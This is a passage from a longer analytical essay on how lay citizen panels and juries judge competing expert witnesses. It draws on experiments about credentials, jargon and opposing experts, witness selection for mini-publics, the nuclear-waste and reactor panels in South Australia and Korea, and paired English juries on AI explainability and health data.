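Jurors pay electricity bills and know their own town's economy, so they could check some of the economic claims against experience. But they also had less of an argument to weigh on health and wildlife, because witnesses against wind farms had raised harm to both and those in favour had given little evidence in reply. The jurors may have pressed harder on health on the first Saturday, when they questioned the witnesses, but nobody transcribed that day.

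### Credentials and jargon

Court juries have faced rival experts for much longer than citizen panels have, and researchers have studied them more closely. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reviews a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may ask witnesses questions. Of the 257 questions they asked experts, only about 15 (5.8 per cent) concerned credentials or experience, while a third concerned the cause of the injury or loss. In videotaped deliberations, the jurors discussed the content of the testimony, and those who understood it best tended to have the most influence.

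These jurors were clearly trying to weigh the evidence. But an expert in an American trial normally describes their qualifications before testifying, so jurors have little reason to ask about them. A juror can also ask only about causes and still find a professor from a famous university more convincing. To separate the influence of the testimony from that of the credentials, researchers have to change the credentials and keep the testimony the same.

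In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 adults from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company. In half the versions, the biochemist had degrees from prestigious universities, had published 45 articles on cancer and edited a journal. In the others, he had studied at obscure colleges, taught at a large state university and published much less.

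The researchers also varied his language. In the plain version he said that PCBs caused liver disease in several species, while in the technical version he used words such as "hepatomegaly". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The company's expert always had strong credentials and always spoke technically. The mock jurors did not discuss the case. Each gave a verdict and estimated how likely it was that PCBs had caused the illness.

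| Worker's expert | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Cooper and his co-authors conclude that jurors fall back on an expert's credentials when they can't follow the testimony. When the biochemist in their study spoke plainly, strong credentials gave him no advantage. He did somewhat better without them, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

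The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. The gap between the first two groups is about 11 votes out of 12 against 10 out of 16. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time, although the article reports 0.1 per cent. The estimates of probability show the effect more clearly and fit the research on complex language that Salerno and her co-authors reviewed.

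Goldman could reply that the jurors behaved sensibly. If they could not judge the argument, the better-qualified expert was more likely to be right, and the modest biochemist's opponent had stronger credentials than he did. This may justify some of the difference between 49 and 96 per cent, but it cannot justify the effect of jargon. Jurors who heard the eminent biochemist testify in jargon put the probability at 96 per cent, while those who heard him give the same information in plain words put it at 53, even though the jargon gave them no further reason to believe him.

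The experiment supports Levy's prediction that credentials matter more as testimony gets more technical. It can't show whether they matter more than the quality of the evidence, because that quality was the same throughout. The jurors also couldn't ask what a word meant, as members of a panel can. If they could have asked one question about "hepatomegaly", the eminent biochemist's testimony might have belonged in the third row of the table instead of the first.

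### Whether an opponent helps

Supporters of lay panels rely on opposing experts to expose bad arguments. For this to work, an opponent has to do more damage to a weak expert than to a sound one. Hans describes a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera that tested this. Members of the public read about a criminal case in which an expert testified for the defence. The expert's research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Some readers also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticised the defence expert's research methods or did not discuss them.

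Readers convicted more often when an opposing expert testified, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the opponent had discussed its methods. The opponent made them doubt the defence expert in general but did not help them see when the doubt was justified. Hans adds that they did notice some difference between the good and bad research.

This resembles what happened in Oregon, where members came to distrust numbers because two economists gave different ones. Such distrust hurts honest experts, who lose support as soon as anyone qualified disagrees.

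Later experiments have had mixed results. Kovera, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, reports that she and Levett found the same general scepticism in 2009. But in a 2015 experiment, an opposing expert helped jurors judge the research by using a visual demonstration to explain each flaw and why it undermined the conclusion. Cross-examination has helped jurors notice that a study lacked a control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable.

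Opposing experts have often succeeded in countering forensic evidence. Hans cites a 2021 experiment in which a defence expert cancelled out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence, either by calling the print too poor to judge or by stating that it excluded the defendant. An expert who explained the method and its substantial error rates had less effect. In a 2024 experiment, however, testimony about the limits of research on matching firearms weakened the prosecution's case. Mock jurors in a sexual-assault case also acquitted more often after a defence expert explained the limits of a hair comparison, but instructions from the judge made no difference.

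These are successes for the defence, but they only partly answer Levett and Kovera. An opponent who makes jurors doubt everything will also make them doubt bad evidence. To show that jurors can tell good evidence from bad, researchers have to check that jurors still believe sound evidence after the same attack. The fingerprint result is worrying because a flat contradiction worked better than an explanation of what could go wrong.

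Lawyers may not help much in separating sound research from flawed research. In another of Kovera's studies, lawyers each read about a study, either sound or flawed, that an opposing expert planned to present. They questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones, and 95 per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony. Campaign teams before a citizen panel have the same incentive to attack all of the other side's evidence. Members can respond by asking the critic to demonstrate the flaw step by step, as the expert in the 2015 experiment did.

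Some jurors decide which research to believe by whether they agree with its conclusion. In a classic experiment that Hans describes, people read about two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it did and one that it didn't. Supporters of the death penalty found the first study more convincing, while opponents found the second more convincing. After reading both, the two groups were further apart than before. Law students and state judges showed a similar preference for research that agreed with them, so legal training does not remove it. These readers were trusting themselves, unlike Goldman's careful listener or Levy's admirer of credentials.

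### Hairs in a sweatshirt

The most realistic of these experiments used a videotaped trial about a fictional bank robbery. Hans, Kaye and colleagues recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware (*Science in the Jury Box*, 2011). The jurors watched the trial and then deliberated in 60 juries of eight (National Institute of Justice, *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?*, 2005).

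Police had found two hairs in the hood of a sweatshirt near the bank. Their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. This DNA passes only from mother to child, so everyone in the same maternal line shares it, and a match narrows the list of suspects without identifying one. The prosecution's expert estimated that six men in a local population of 29,000 would match. The defence's expert agreed that the samples matched but thought the FBI had not properly allowed for mutations that make some of a person's mitochondrial DNA differ from the rest. She put the number at 57.

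The dispute matters because the jurors also knew that the defendant had a scar like the robber's and had been showing off a roll of cash. Suppose this other evidence makes him 20 times as likely to be the robber as any other matching man, and that one of the matching men did it. If six men match, the probability that he is guilty is 20 / (20 + 5), or 80 per cent. If 57 match, it is 20 / (20 + 56), or about 26 per cent.

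The jurors learned the biology fairly well, with between 66 and 90 per cent answering correctly on most of the central points. The defence had suggested that the hairs might belong to the defendant's half-brother, but the two men had different mothers. Ninety per cent of the jurors knew that mitochondrial DNA comes from the mother, and they rejected this suggestion. They had recognised a bad argument by using something an expert taught them, as Goldman would hope.

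The jurors did less well with probabilities. The prosecutor argued that since 99.98 per cent of white men could not have left the hairs, there was only a 0.02 per cent chance that the defendant was innocent. Some jurors accepted this argument, which ignores the other men who match. Others accepted the defence's claim that the match was worthless because somebody else could have left the hairs. *Science in the Jury Box* reports that errors favouring the defence were more common, so the jurors as a group had not been overawed by the prosecution's figure. A quarter of them thought that contamination of the samples was likely, though neither side had suggested it.

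Discussion improved the jurors' understanding, and Hans reports that those with less formal education gained the most. Copies of the experts' slides and a checklist of questions also seemed to help, though the results were mixed. The checklist asked whether each expert had calculated the number of matching men correctly. But the questions that jurors answered well were mainly about biology that both experts accepted, so a juror could get all of them right without knowing whether to believe the estimate of six matching men or the estimate of 57.

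### Learning facts and judging experts

Deliberative polls raise the same problem. Organisers ask participants factual questions before and after the event, and participants usually get more of them right the second time. Rountree cites research in which other kinds of deliberation also increased people's knowledge. In Oregon, voters who had not taken part in a Review but read its statement learned more than those who read the official summaries or the campaigns' paid arguments.

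These gains show that ordinary people can absorb technical material, despite complaints that they will not. But organisers can mark a factual question only if they know the answer, so they have to leave out the claims that the experts dispute. A quiz for the flood jury could ask how many years of readings the river gauge has, or what a "100-year flood" means. Hale and Okafor would agree on both answers, so a juror could get full marks and still side with the wrong hydrologist.

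In the PCB experiment, mock jurors who heard technical language remembered the testimony about as well as the other jurors, but the biochemist's credentials still affected how much they believed him. Cooper and his colleagues tested the jurors with ten true-or-false questions, nine of them about the experts' testimony. The average score was 7.27, with no significant difference between the four groups.

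Knowledge is more useful when it contradicts a witness's claim. The rule about maternal inheritance excluded the half-brother, and the text of the tribal agreement refuted the supposed promise. In both cases the members needed only one fact and a short step of reasoning. Choosing between 25 and 60 years of river readings takes a long chain of judgments, and no single fact in the briefing will settle it. It would be a better test of a panel to ask members why the experts disagree and what evidence would show that one of them is wrong.

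### An experiment that would settle the question

Cooper and his colleagues varied the expert's credentials but not the evidence. Levett and Kovera varied the evidence and tried to vary the expert's credibility, but the second change did not work on their readers. A decisive experiment would vary both and use panels that can question the witnesses and discuss what they hear.

Researchers could simulate a river on a computer, so that they know the true height of its 100-year flood. They would then train two actors to testify as hydrologists. One would use a method that suits this river, and the other a method with a flaw that real hydrologists agree is serious. Both would practise answers to likely questions and perform equally well. The actor with the better credentials would present the sound argument in half the panels and the flawed one in the rest. Each of these two sets of panels would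 be split again, with half hearing technical language and half plain language.

Members would privately estimate the height of the flood before the testimony, after it and again after their discussion. They would give a range as well as a figure, so that they express uncertainty in numbers rather than with words like "could". Some panels should hear the expert with sound evidence without an opponent, to test whether opposition makes members doubt good evidence as well as bad.

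Most panels will choose the sound argument, whoever presents it, if members weigh the evidence. If members instead trust the person, they will follow the better credentials and be wrong about half the time. Levy would expect credentials to have a larger effect in the panels that hear technical language. If discussion corrects members' errors, their private estimates should move towards the truth between the second and third rounds.

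The experiment would have to be large. People who hear the same performance and talk to each other do not make independent judgments, so the researchers should count panels, not members. Suppose that giving the sound expert the better credentials raises the share of panels that choose correctly from 50 to 75 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, they would need about 116 panels, or some 1,400 people in groups of 12. Testing whether technical language increases the effect by another 25 percentage points would take about four times as many. The first test needs roughly twice as many groups as the DNA experiment had, and the second nearly eight times as many.

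## Whether the choice and order of witnesses decides the outcome

Organisers choose the witnesses for a real panel, whereas in an experiment researchers choose them and can show that they treated both sides alike. People who dislike a panel's verdict often blame the witness list, as opponents of abortion did in Ireland. Sceptics add that organisers can steer a panel without breaking any rules, and even without meaning to. Testing this requires finding out whether the verdict depends on who speaks first, who is on the list, and how much time each view gets. The best experiment so far tested the order of speakers.

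### Health experts first or lawyers first

In March 2021, researchers in Finland held an online mini-public on COVID-19 restrictions. They invited a random sample of 6,000 residents, of whom 261 filled in a survey, 163 volunteered, and 70 completed a weekend of meetings lasting about four hours a day. The 70 roughly matched the population on age and gender, but 64 per cent were highly educated, compared with 23 per cent of Finns.

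The researchers divided the participants into two groups of 35 that had no contact with each other. On Saturday, one group questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, while the other questioned an epidemiologist and the doctor in charge of a city's response to the virus. On Sunday, the groups swapped experts. The experts gave no lectures. Participants watched short videos about the experts' backgrounds, wrote questions in groups of six to eight, heard the answers in a joint session and went back to their small groups to discuss them.

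The researchers had three hypotheses:

- Hearing health experts makes people more supportive of restrictions.
- Hearing legal and social experts makes people more critical of them.
- The experts who speak first have the stronger effect, because they set the terms of the discussion.

The two pairs did give different accounts. The lawyer and the sociologist stressed basic rights and how restrictions had deepened inequality. The health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules, and treated the law mainly as a tool for controlling disease.

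Participants answered a survey when they were recruited and again at the end of each day. They indicated whether they agreed with three statements: that the government had violated basic rights unnecessarily, that it should rely on clear orders instead of recommendations, and that preventing infections and protecting hospitals mattered most, even at great cost. They also rated five restrictions, such as closing schools, from 0 to 10. The researchers added up these ratings to form an index from 0 to 50. The average at the start was 36.

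One result fitted the first hypothesis. The group that started with the health experts moved clearly towards preferring orders to recommendations on the Saturday, but moved back on the Sunday after hearing the lawyer and the sociologist. Changes on the other two statements were small enough to be due to chance.

On the index, both groups became slightly more supportive of restrictions. Support rose more in whichever group was hearing the legal and social experts, by 0.66 points on the Saturday and 0.31 points on the Sunday. Both differences run against the hypotheses but are far too small to mean anything. The worsening epidemic probably caused some of the overall rise. The researchers concluded that neither the experts' field nor their order had a systematic effect on opinions.

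### What 70 people could reveal

An experiment of this size could reliably detect only a large effect. If people's scores before and after the weekend had a correlation of 0.8, the change in score would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The researchers would then have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the groups of about 5 points, or one point on each of the five ten-point scales.

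The experiment would have missed an effect half that size about seven times in ten. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of that size could turn an even split into roughly 58 to 42, a shift that would have reversed the Irish ballot on whether to delete the Eighth Amendment. These figures overstate the experiment's ability to detect an effect, because they treat the participants as independent, although all 35 people in a group attended the same hearings.

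The hearing was also a weak test of the charge against organisers. The experts were moderate, all of them thought Finland had done relatively well, and none had the job of winning the argument. Participants had lived with the subject for a year and scored 32 out of 40 on a quiz before they began, so they had less to learn from any witness than a jury on nuclear waste would. The researchers suspect that the question-and-answer format kept the experts from dominating participants. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that heard lectures instead.

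Above all, both groups eventually heard the same four people, so the experiment provides little evidence about a panel that never hears the lawyers. The closest evidence comes from the Saturday evening, when each group had heard only one pair. The group that had heard the health experts was then more in favour of strict orders than it was a day later.

*Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* compares a deliberative process with an online tool. It concludes that experts are bound to be heavily involved because climate policy takes so much technical knowledge, and that their involvement steers the results. Users of the online tool may not notice the experts' design choices, because those choices look like facts. The Finnish comparison could not have detected this kind of influence, which would have affected both groups equally.

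### How the Scottish juries got their witnesses

The organisers of the three Scottish juries on wind farms first planned to have four witnesses. Two impartial ones would explain climate change and wind energy, then a supporter and an opponent would argue about wind farms. Representatives of Scotland Against Spin, a campaign against wind farms, sat on the advisory group and doubted that one person could cover wind energy impartially. The organisers gave way and replaced the impartial witness on wind energy with two who held opposing views, leaving only one neutral witness (Roberts and Escobar, 2015, *Involving communities in deliberation*).

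The advocates therefore had to inform the jurors as well as persuade them, and some had to explain more than others. In Coldstream, one supporter of wind farms used part of his time to explain planning policy, which the neutral witness had not covered. The organisers thought this put him at a disadvantage. In the session on wind energy, the supporter explained technical terms while his opponent talked about how turbines affect people who live near them. Jurors and other witnesses also questioned whether the neutral witness was neutral, and Roberts and colleagues quote a complaint that there was nobody to cross-examine him.

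The advisory group was also unbalanced. A wind-industry organisation objected that it had no seat on the group. The organisers had planned for the industry to appear as witnesses, and had not expected the campaigners on the group to testify. One of those campaigners had to testify after all, so their side both helped design the hearing and gave evidence at it, while the industry only gave evidence. The organisers later accepted that leaving the industry off the group was a mistake.

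The Helensburgh jury gives some support to the fear that a witness can swing a jury. The jury as a whole moved sharply against wind farms, and at least two jurors who had favoured wind power told an observer that they were now against it. They admitted that the opponent's arguments had not convinced them. He had been passionate and his slides were easy to follow, while the supporter had shown little enthusiasm. The organisers had tossed a coin to decide who spoke first, but one of them noticed that the opponent was also getting to answer first more often, and the facilitator corrected this.

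At least four of the same five witnesses testified in Aberfeldy, where jurors were slower to take sides. These jurors lived near a wind farm and could compare the testimony with what they had seen. Some pointed out that its construction had brought customers to local businesses but no permanent jobs. Helensburgh had only a disputed proposal for a wind farm. The witness list did not decide the verdict by itself, but a forceful speaker may have the most influence over people who cannot check his claims against their own experience.

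The jurors mostly enjoyed the process, and 97 per cent said they would take part in another. Only two of the seven witnesses said the same. The witnesses had spent between 8 and 24 hours on each jury, and the project paid only their travel costs. All seven disliked the for-and-against format, mostly because they thought the issue had more than two sides. Each thought his own evidence was sound and his opponents' evidence was misleading, and they complained that witnesses faced no consequences for giving bad evidence. Three suggested that the organisers should have screened the evidence, but none of the seven had sent in his slides beforehand when the organisers asked.

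Their reluctance matters because it affects who testifies next time. People who are paid to represent an industry, or who care passionately about stopping it, have much more reason to give up a Saturday than an informed person with no strong view. Organisers who want a balanced list may therefore end up with a polarised one.

### Who gets invited

The Scottish researchers published these difficulties, but most organisers reveal much less. In *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, Roberts, Salamon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the public reports of 23 British mini-publics on climate change held since 2019, which heard 476 witnesses in total. Nineteen reports named who was responsible for finding witnesses, usually an oversight panel. The other four did not say how witnesses were chosen. None of the 23 clearly explained what made one expert preferable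 to another.

The reports described the members, including their age, gender, ethnicity and income, but gave no such information about the witnesses. Twenty mentioned that the organisers had paid the members, but none mentioned paying witnesses, although every event took place in the evening or at a weekend. Salamon, Lightbody and colleagues (2025), in *The role of experts in climate assemblies*, conclude from the same 23 cases that organisers show little sign of considering equality and diversity when they recruit experts.

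In some cases the same people chose the witnesses and testified. At Scotland's Climate Assembly of 2020–21, an expert Evidence Group influenced the programme, identified the witnesses, gave evidence and commented on the draft recommendations. *Generative learning*, a guide from the British public participation charity Involve, also allows experts to sit on the advisory group. This saves time and keeps the programme coherent. But if the experts in such a group share a mistaken belief, it can affect every stage of the hearing, and they are unlikely to invite a witness who would correct it.

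If panels keep calling the same few experts, the same mistake could spread from one panel to the next. The review found that 45 of the 476 witnesses, or 9 per cent, had testified to more than one panel, and that three academics had each appeared at five or six. The review takes this as a sign that the same people are not testifying everywhere. Those 45 witnesses must account for at least 19 per cent of all appearances, but most of the testimony came from people who appeared once.

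None of this shows that anyone slanted a witness list, and better records might prove that most organisers chose well. But at present, a citizen who suspects an organiser of slanting the evidence usually has no way to check.

### How each way of choosing fails

**The commissioning authority or its organisers** can choose witnesses quickly, but they tend to invite people they already know. *Choosing Expert Speakers* (Carson and Schecter, 2017), which draws on the experience of an Australian foundation that runs mini-publics, warns that the press and the public will probably suspect that the choice was rigged even when the authority has tried hard to be fair. That suspicion can damage the panel's reputation as much as actual rigging would.

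**An advisory group of specialists** knows who the competent experts are, but may see the problem only from the perspective of its own fields. Before an Australian consensus conference on genetically modified food in 1999, a committee of experts on the topic picked the witnesses. The citizens on the panel asked for an ethicist, which the committee had not thought of. They noticed that gap because anybody can see that gene technology raises moral questions, but they would have been much less likely to notice a missing branch of genetics.

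**A balanced board of stakeholders** lets each side watch the other. But somebody has to decide which interests count, as the wind industry's complaint in Scotland showed. Roberts and Escobar also think that including consumer groups and community wind organisations might have helped. Board members may also bargain with each other. Scotland Against Spin probably had a fair point about impartiality, but its objection meant that the jurors heard from one fewer person who was trying to explain the subject rather than win an argument.

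**Rival teams**, as in Oregon, have good reason to find the strongest case for their own side. But if the hearing depends on both teams, either can block it by withdrawing. In 2000 an Australian citizens' jury considered a law that would put a refundable deposit on drink containers. Speakers from the drinks and packaging industries withdrew at the last minute. To keep the evidence balanced, the organisers told the experts who favoured the law to stay away too, and gave the jurors a library of written information. Organisers could instead warn both sides that the hearing will go ahead even if one withdraws, and ask an independent expert to present the missing case.

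Of the groups that could choose the witnesses, the members themselves are the hardest to accuse of rigging the list. Experts may also find it harder to refuse them. Roberts and Lightbody (2017) reviewed ten projects in *Experts and evidence in public decision making* and found that recruiters had more success where the jurors had named the people they wanted. But members favour experts who share their views. They also ask for celebrities, who are rarely free, as Carson and Schecter report. By the time members know what they need to ask, the right expert may be unable to come. When more than 300 jurors in South Australia tried to rank their preferred witnesses together, the session was somewhat chaotic.

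Letting members choose their experts could still make outsiders more willing to trust the result. *The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, describes a survey experiment designed to test this. It uses the Dutch climate assembly of 2025, whose members chose their experts as far as possible. Half of the respondents read that the members had decided whom to invite, and the other half read only that experts had informed the members. The experiment can show whether the public trusts evidence more when members choose the experts, but the public could trust it even if the members chose badly.

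Since the methods fail in different ways, organisers can combine them. Two panels on a 30-year infrastructure plan for the Australian state of Victoria did this in 2016. An oversight panel chose the witnesses for the first day, and the jurors chose the later ones once they knew more. Organisers could also let each side add names to the initial list, and publish the names of everyone they invited, including those who refused. Critics could then at least see whether an imbalance came from the invitations or the refusals.

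### When equal time misleads

Carson and Schecter want to find a way to match every speaker with someone who holds a contrary view. This protects a panel from hearing only the sponsor's side, but it can also hide how much support each view has, as it would in the flood case if eight in ten hydrologists agreed with Hale. Leaving out the dissenters would give the members a more accurate picture of expert opinion, but they could not then discover that the dissenters were right.

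How much harm each mistake does depends on how well the panel judges. Suppose that when specialists are divided 19 to 1, the majority is right 95 per cent of the time, and that a panel that hears one witness from each side, without knowing how much support each has, picks the right one 75 per cent of the time. A panel that heard only the majority view and accepted it would be right 95 per cent of the time, so equal time would lower its accuracy to 75 per cent. If specialists were evenly divided, a panel that heard only one view and accepted it would be right half the time, and equal time would raise this to 75 per cent.

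The panel can avoid most of the harm if somebody tells it how expert opinion is divided. If the members find the lone dissenter more convincing, the chance that the dissenter is right rises, given the figures above, from 5 per cent to only about 14 per cent. The members should still go with the majority if they have to decide that day, but they have good reason to ask the other specialists for a reply. Without knowing about the 19 to 1 split, they would have believed the dissenter.

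Somebody then has to count the specialists, and both sides will argue over whom to include. They will also argue over how many reached their view independently, as with Hale's four supporters. A neutral witness could report the division of opinion and explain where it comes from, and both sides could challenge this account in front of the panel. If nobody has measured opinion in a field, the witness should say so rather than guess.

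Panels should hear opposing views on policy even when scientists agree. In 2007 the British government held a Climate Change Citizens' Summit as part of its consultation on a draft climate law. According to Roberts and colleagues, the government's speaker had 20 minutes, while those from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five, and nobody put an opposing argument. People who accept the science can disagree about who should pay for cutting emissions, and the participants needed to hear that disagreement. It would still have been reasonable not to give equal time to someone who denied that the climate was warming. Organisers should therefore decide how to balance views separately for each question, even when one witness speaks to several of them.

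### Parallel panels

An assembly of 100 people could repeat the Finnish experiment under harsher conditions at little extra cost. Organisers would split the members in half, have each half hear a committed advocate for a different side, and then swap the advocates. Members would vote privately before the first witness and after each session. This would show how far a strong speaker moves people and whether the other side can move them back.

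To find out whether the witness list matters, researchers would need to run parallel panels, dividing a random sample of citizens into groups of 12 and giving them all the same question. Some panels would hear one witness from each side, others would hear witnesses in proportion to opinion among specialists, and the rest would hear only the majority view. Several different groups of witnesses should present each list, so that a single gifted speaker cannot decide the result. If a tenth of the variation in how far people change their minds lies between panels, each list would need about 25 panels to detect an effect half the size of the smallest one the Finnish researchers could reliably have found. The three lists together would require 900 people.

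Several independent teams could test whether organisers' choices steer verdicts by each designing a hearing on the same dispute and running it with several panels of citizens drawn from the same lottery. If panels under one team agreed with one another much more than with panels under other teams, the organisers' choices would be steering the verdicts, intentionally or not. If panels differed as much within a team as between teams, the claim that organisers steer the verdict would fail for that dispute.

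## Whether panels reach the right answer, and the same answer twice

Parallel panels could show that organisers steer a verdict, but nobody could tell which verdict was right without already knowing the correct answer. Authorities seldom convene citizens on questions whose answer is known.

The final vote also combines several judgments. Suppose a state asks a citizens' jury whether to store other countries' nuclear waste for a fee. Each member must judge how much the customers would pay, how likely a leak is, how much money would justify that risk, and whether people living near the site should be able to refuse. The first two questions have correct answers, although it could take decades to learn them, while the other two are about values. A member who gets both forecasts wrong may still vote as she would have with the right ones, and two members with equally accurate forecasts can vote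 differently.

Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and one way to get it is to repeat the hearing with a second panel. If the two panels give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question of fact, one of them must be wrong. If pairs of panels disagree on 30 per cent of such questions, their average accuracy can't be higher than 85 per cent. Agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy, because both panels may make the same error, such as believing the same mistaken witness.

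### Two nuclear verdicts

South Australia asked a citizens' jury about nuclear waste. In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that the state pursue a business storing it. Green, in *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, an article for an anti-nuclear newsletter, puts the planned imports at 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste. The whole economic case depended on the price customers would pay, which was a guess because there was no established market for the service.

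The jury of about 350 people met over three weekends in October and November, and its members helped choose the witnesses. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that there were more than 100 witnesses, including specialists in economics, safety and the environment, people from the industry, and Aboriginal representatives. The jury therefore heard from many specialists rather than two opposing teams.

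Two thirds of the South Australian jury did not want the nuclear waste "under any circumstances", and the other third would have pursued the plan on certain conditions. (SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* gives the share against as 70 per cent.) The jurors had no confidence in the economic case, thought they had too little information to support a yes, and doubted that the government could build, run and regulate the site properly. They also noted that Aboriginal people had not consented.

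Only some of these reasons could prove mistaken. The economic case was a forecast, and the state never built the facility, so nobody will learn whether it would have made money. Consent was a matter of values, at least once the jurors knew that Aboriginal communities objected. The complaint about missing information was a decision about who should have to prove what. A juror who thought that giving up a very large profit was the worse mistake could have voted yes on the same evidence.

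In 2017, a South Korean panel had to decide whether to finish two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which President Moon Jae-in had promised during his campaign to stop. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the work was 29.5 per cent complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won (about $1.4 billion) when the government suspended it. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* reports that a state commission interviewed 20,006 people by telephone and invited 500 to join the panel. Of these, 478 came to the first meeting in September and 471 stayed to vote after a three-day session in October.

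The Korean organisers arranged the dispute as a contest between two sides. Participedia describes a 70-page sourcebook of four chapters, the first two written by the commission, on the procedure and on nuclear power and Korea's energy history. The main organisations on each side wrote one of the other two chapters. Members also heard presentations from interest groups and answered the same survey four times.

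In the last survey, 59.5 per cent voted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent to abandon them. The head of the commission, Kim Ji-hyung, said that members had become increasingly convinced and that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views (Jung 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). The commission said that members cited the stability of the power supply as a main reason.

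The same members answered a broader question about the future of nuclear power. Power Magazine reports that 53.2 per cent wanted the country to rely on it less, 35.5 per cent wanted no change and 9.7 per cent wanted more. So at least 13 per cent of the panel must have voted both to finish these two reactors and to reduce nuclear power overall. That combination is reasonable, because the money already spent could not be recovered and completing a reactor that is nearly a third built costs less than building a new one. A panel that was simply for or against nuclear power would probably have answered both questions the same way.

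The two panels considered different questions about nuclear power, so their verdicts don't show that lay people contradicted themselves. The South Australian jury considered a new business with uncertain customers, while Moon's panel considered a partly completed investment in the country's own electricity. The panels are more useful as evidence of how much organisers control the result. Moon wanted to cancel the reactors, but his panel voted to complete them. The South Australian government had put considerable effort into exploring the waste plan, but its jury rejected it. If either government was trying to fix the result, it failed.

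The governments also responded differently, though neither response shows whether the panel was right. Moon accepted the result and asked supporters of his pledge to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. South Australia's premier, Jay Weatherill, said he had to consider all of the community's views, and The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) presented this as a sign that the debate was not over.

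Korean organisers have since shown that members of another panel, on where to store spent nuclear fuel, learned something. The share of correct answers to questions about energy imports rose from 48.2 to 68.5 per cent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal" of Spent Nuclear*. But like the quizzes in deliberative polls, such questions don't cover what the experts dispute.

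### Juries run twice

The best evidence on whether panels reach the same verdict twice comes from a series of paired juries in England. The two juries in each pair had different members but the same question, programme and witnesses. The social enterprise Citizens' Juries c.i.c. ran them all with the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that Ned Crosby founded to develop the citizens' jury.

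*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the votes of two 18-member juries that met for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. They considered whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems should explain their decisions even if this made the systems less accurate. Jurors heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations, as well as neutral witnesses on the law and the technology. They then chose between three imaginary systems in four situations. System A was 75 per cent accurate and explained its decisions fully, System B was 85 per cent accurate and explained them partly, and System C was 95 per cent accurate and gave no explanation.

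| Decision for the system to make | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

These votes combine both juries, but the juries must have agreed on the two medical questions. Even if all five supporters of System B for strokes had sat on the same jury, 13 of its 18 members would have voted for System C. Jurors reasoned that a patient having a stroke needs a correct diagnosis quickly and can hear the explanation later. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, can use an explanation to challenge the decision or do better next time.

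The juries differed on job applicants. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, but in Manchester the votes split evenly, with six for each system. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time in a single comparison, but there were four comparisons, so the chance of finding at least one was closer to 7 per cent. The two juries may have had different discussions, or Coventry's lottery may have happened to select more people who like a compromise.

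The agreement on the medical questions is less reassuring than it looks, because the organisers supplied the figures and jurors did not have to decide whether a system really was 95 per cent accurate. The juries' sponsors included the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which was preparing guidance with The Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for AI. Their *Project explAIn* (2019) concedes that the hearing arguably overemphasised the accuracy of some systems and left out information about their robustness. A system that is not robust may do well on the patients in its test data and worse on those at another hospital. If System C's accuracy would fall to 80 per cent there, the hospital would do better with System B, which is 85 per cent accurate and also offers some explanation. Both juries would then have recommended the wrong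 system for the same reason, and comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake.

Some experts also reject the choice itself, because they think engineers can find ways to explain even very accurate systems. The organisers knew this but wanted a clear choice, which made the votes easier to interpret but the question less like the one hospitals face.

A second pair of juries met in Manchester and York to consider who should be allowed to use anonymous patient records from the National Health Service (NHS). Tully, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Commercial use of health data*, asked the 18 jurors on each panel about eight possible uses, before and after a four-day hearing. The first four were plans by Connected Health Cities, a public programme in the north of England, and the last four were hypothetical requests from companies.

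| Use of patient records | Manchester, yes votes before and after | York, yes votes before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Helping paramedics to recognise strokes | 15, then 17 | 15, then 18 |
| Finding frail elderly patients who need more care | 16, then 9 | 14, then 13 |
| Improving care for people with alcohol problems | 12, then 13 | 11, then 16 |
| Planning for demand at emergency departments | 13, then 10 | 13, then 13 |
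| A drug company's study of diabetes prescriptions | 8, then 13 | 10, then 14 |
| A software company's tool for diagnosing sepsis | 8, then 15 | 5, then 15 |
| A fitness app | 2, then 1 | 5, then 1 |
| A health club chain's study of heart attacks | 5, then 0 | 4, then 0 |

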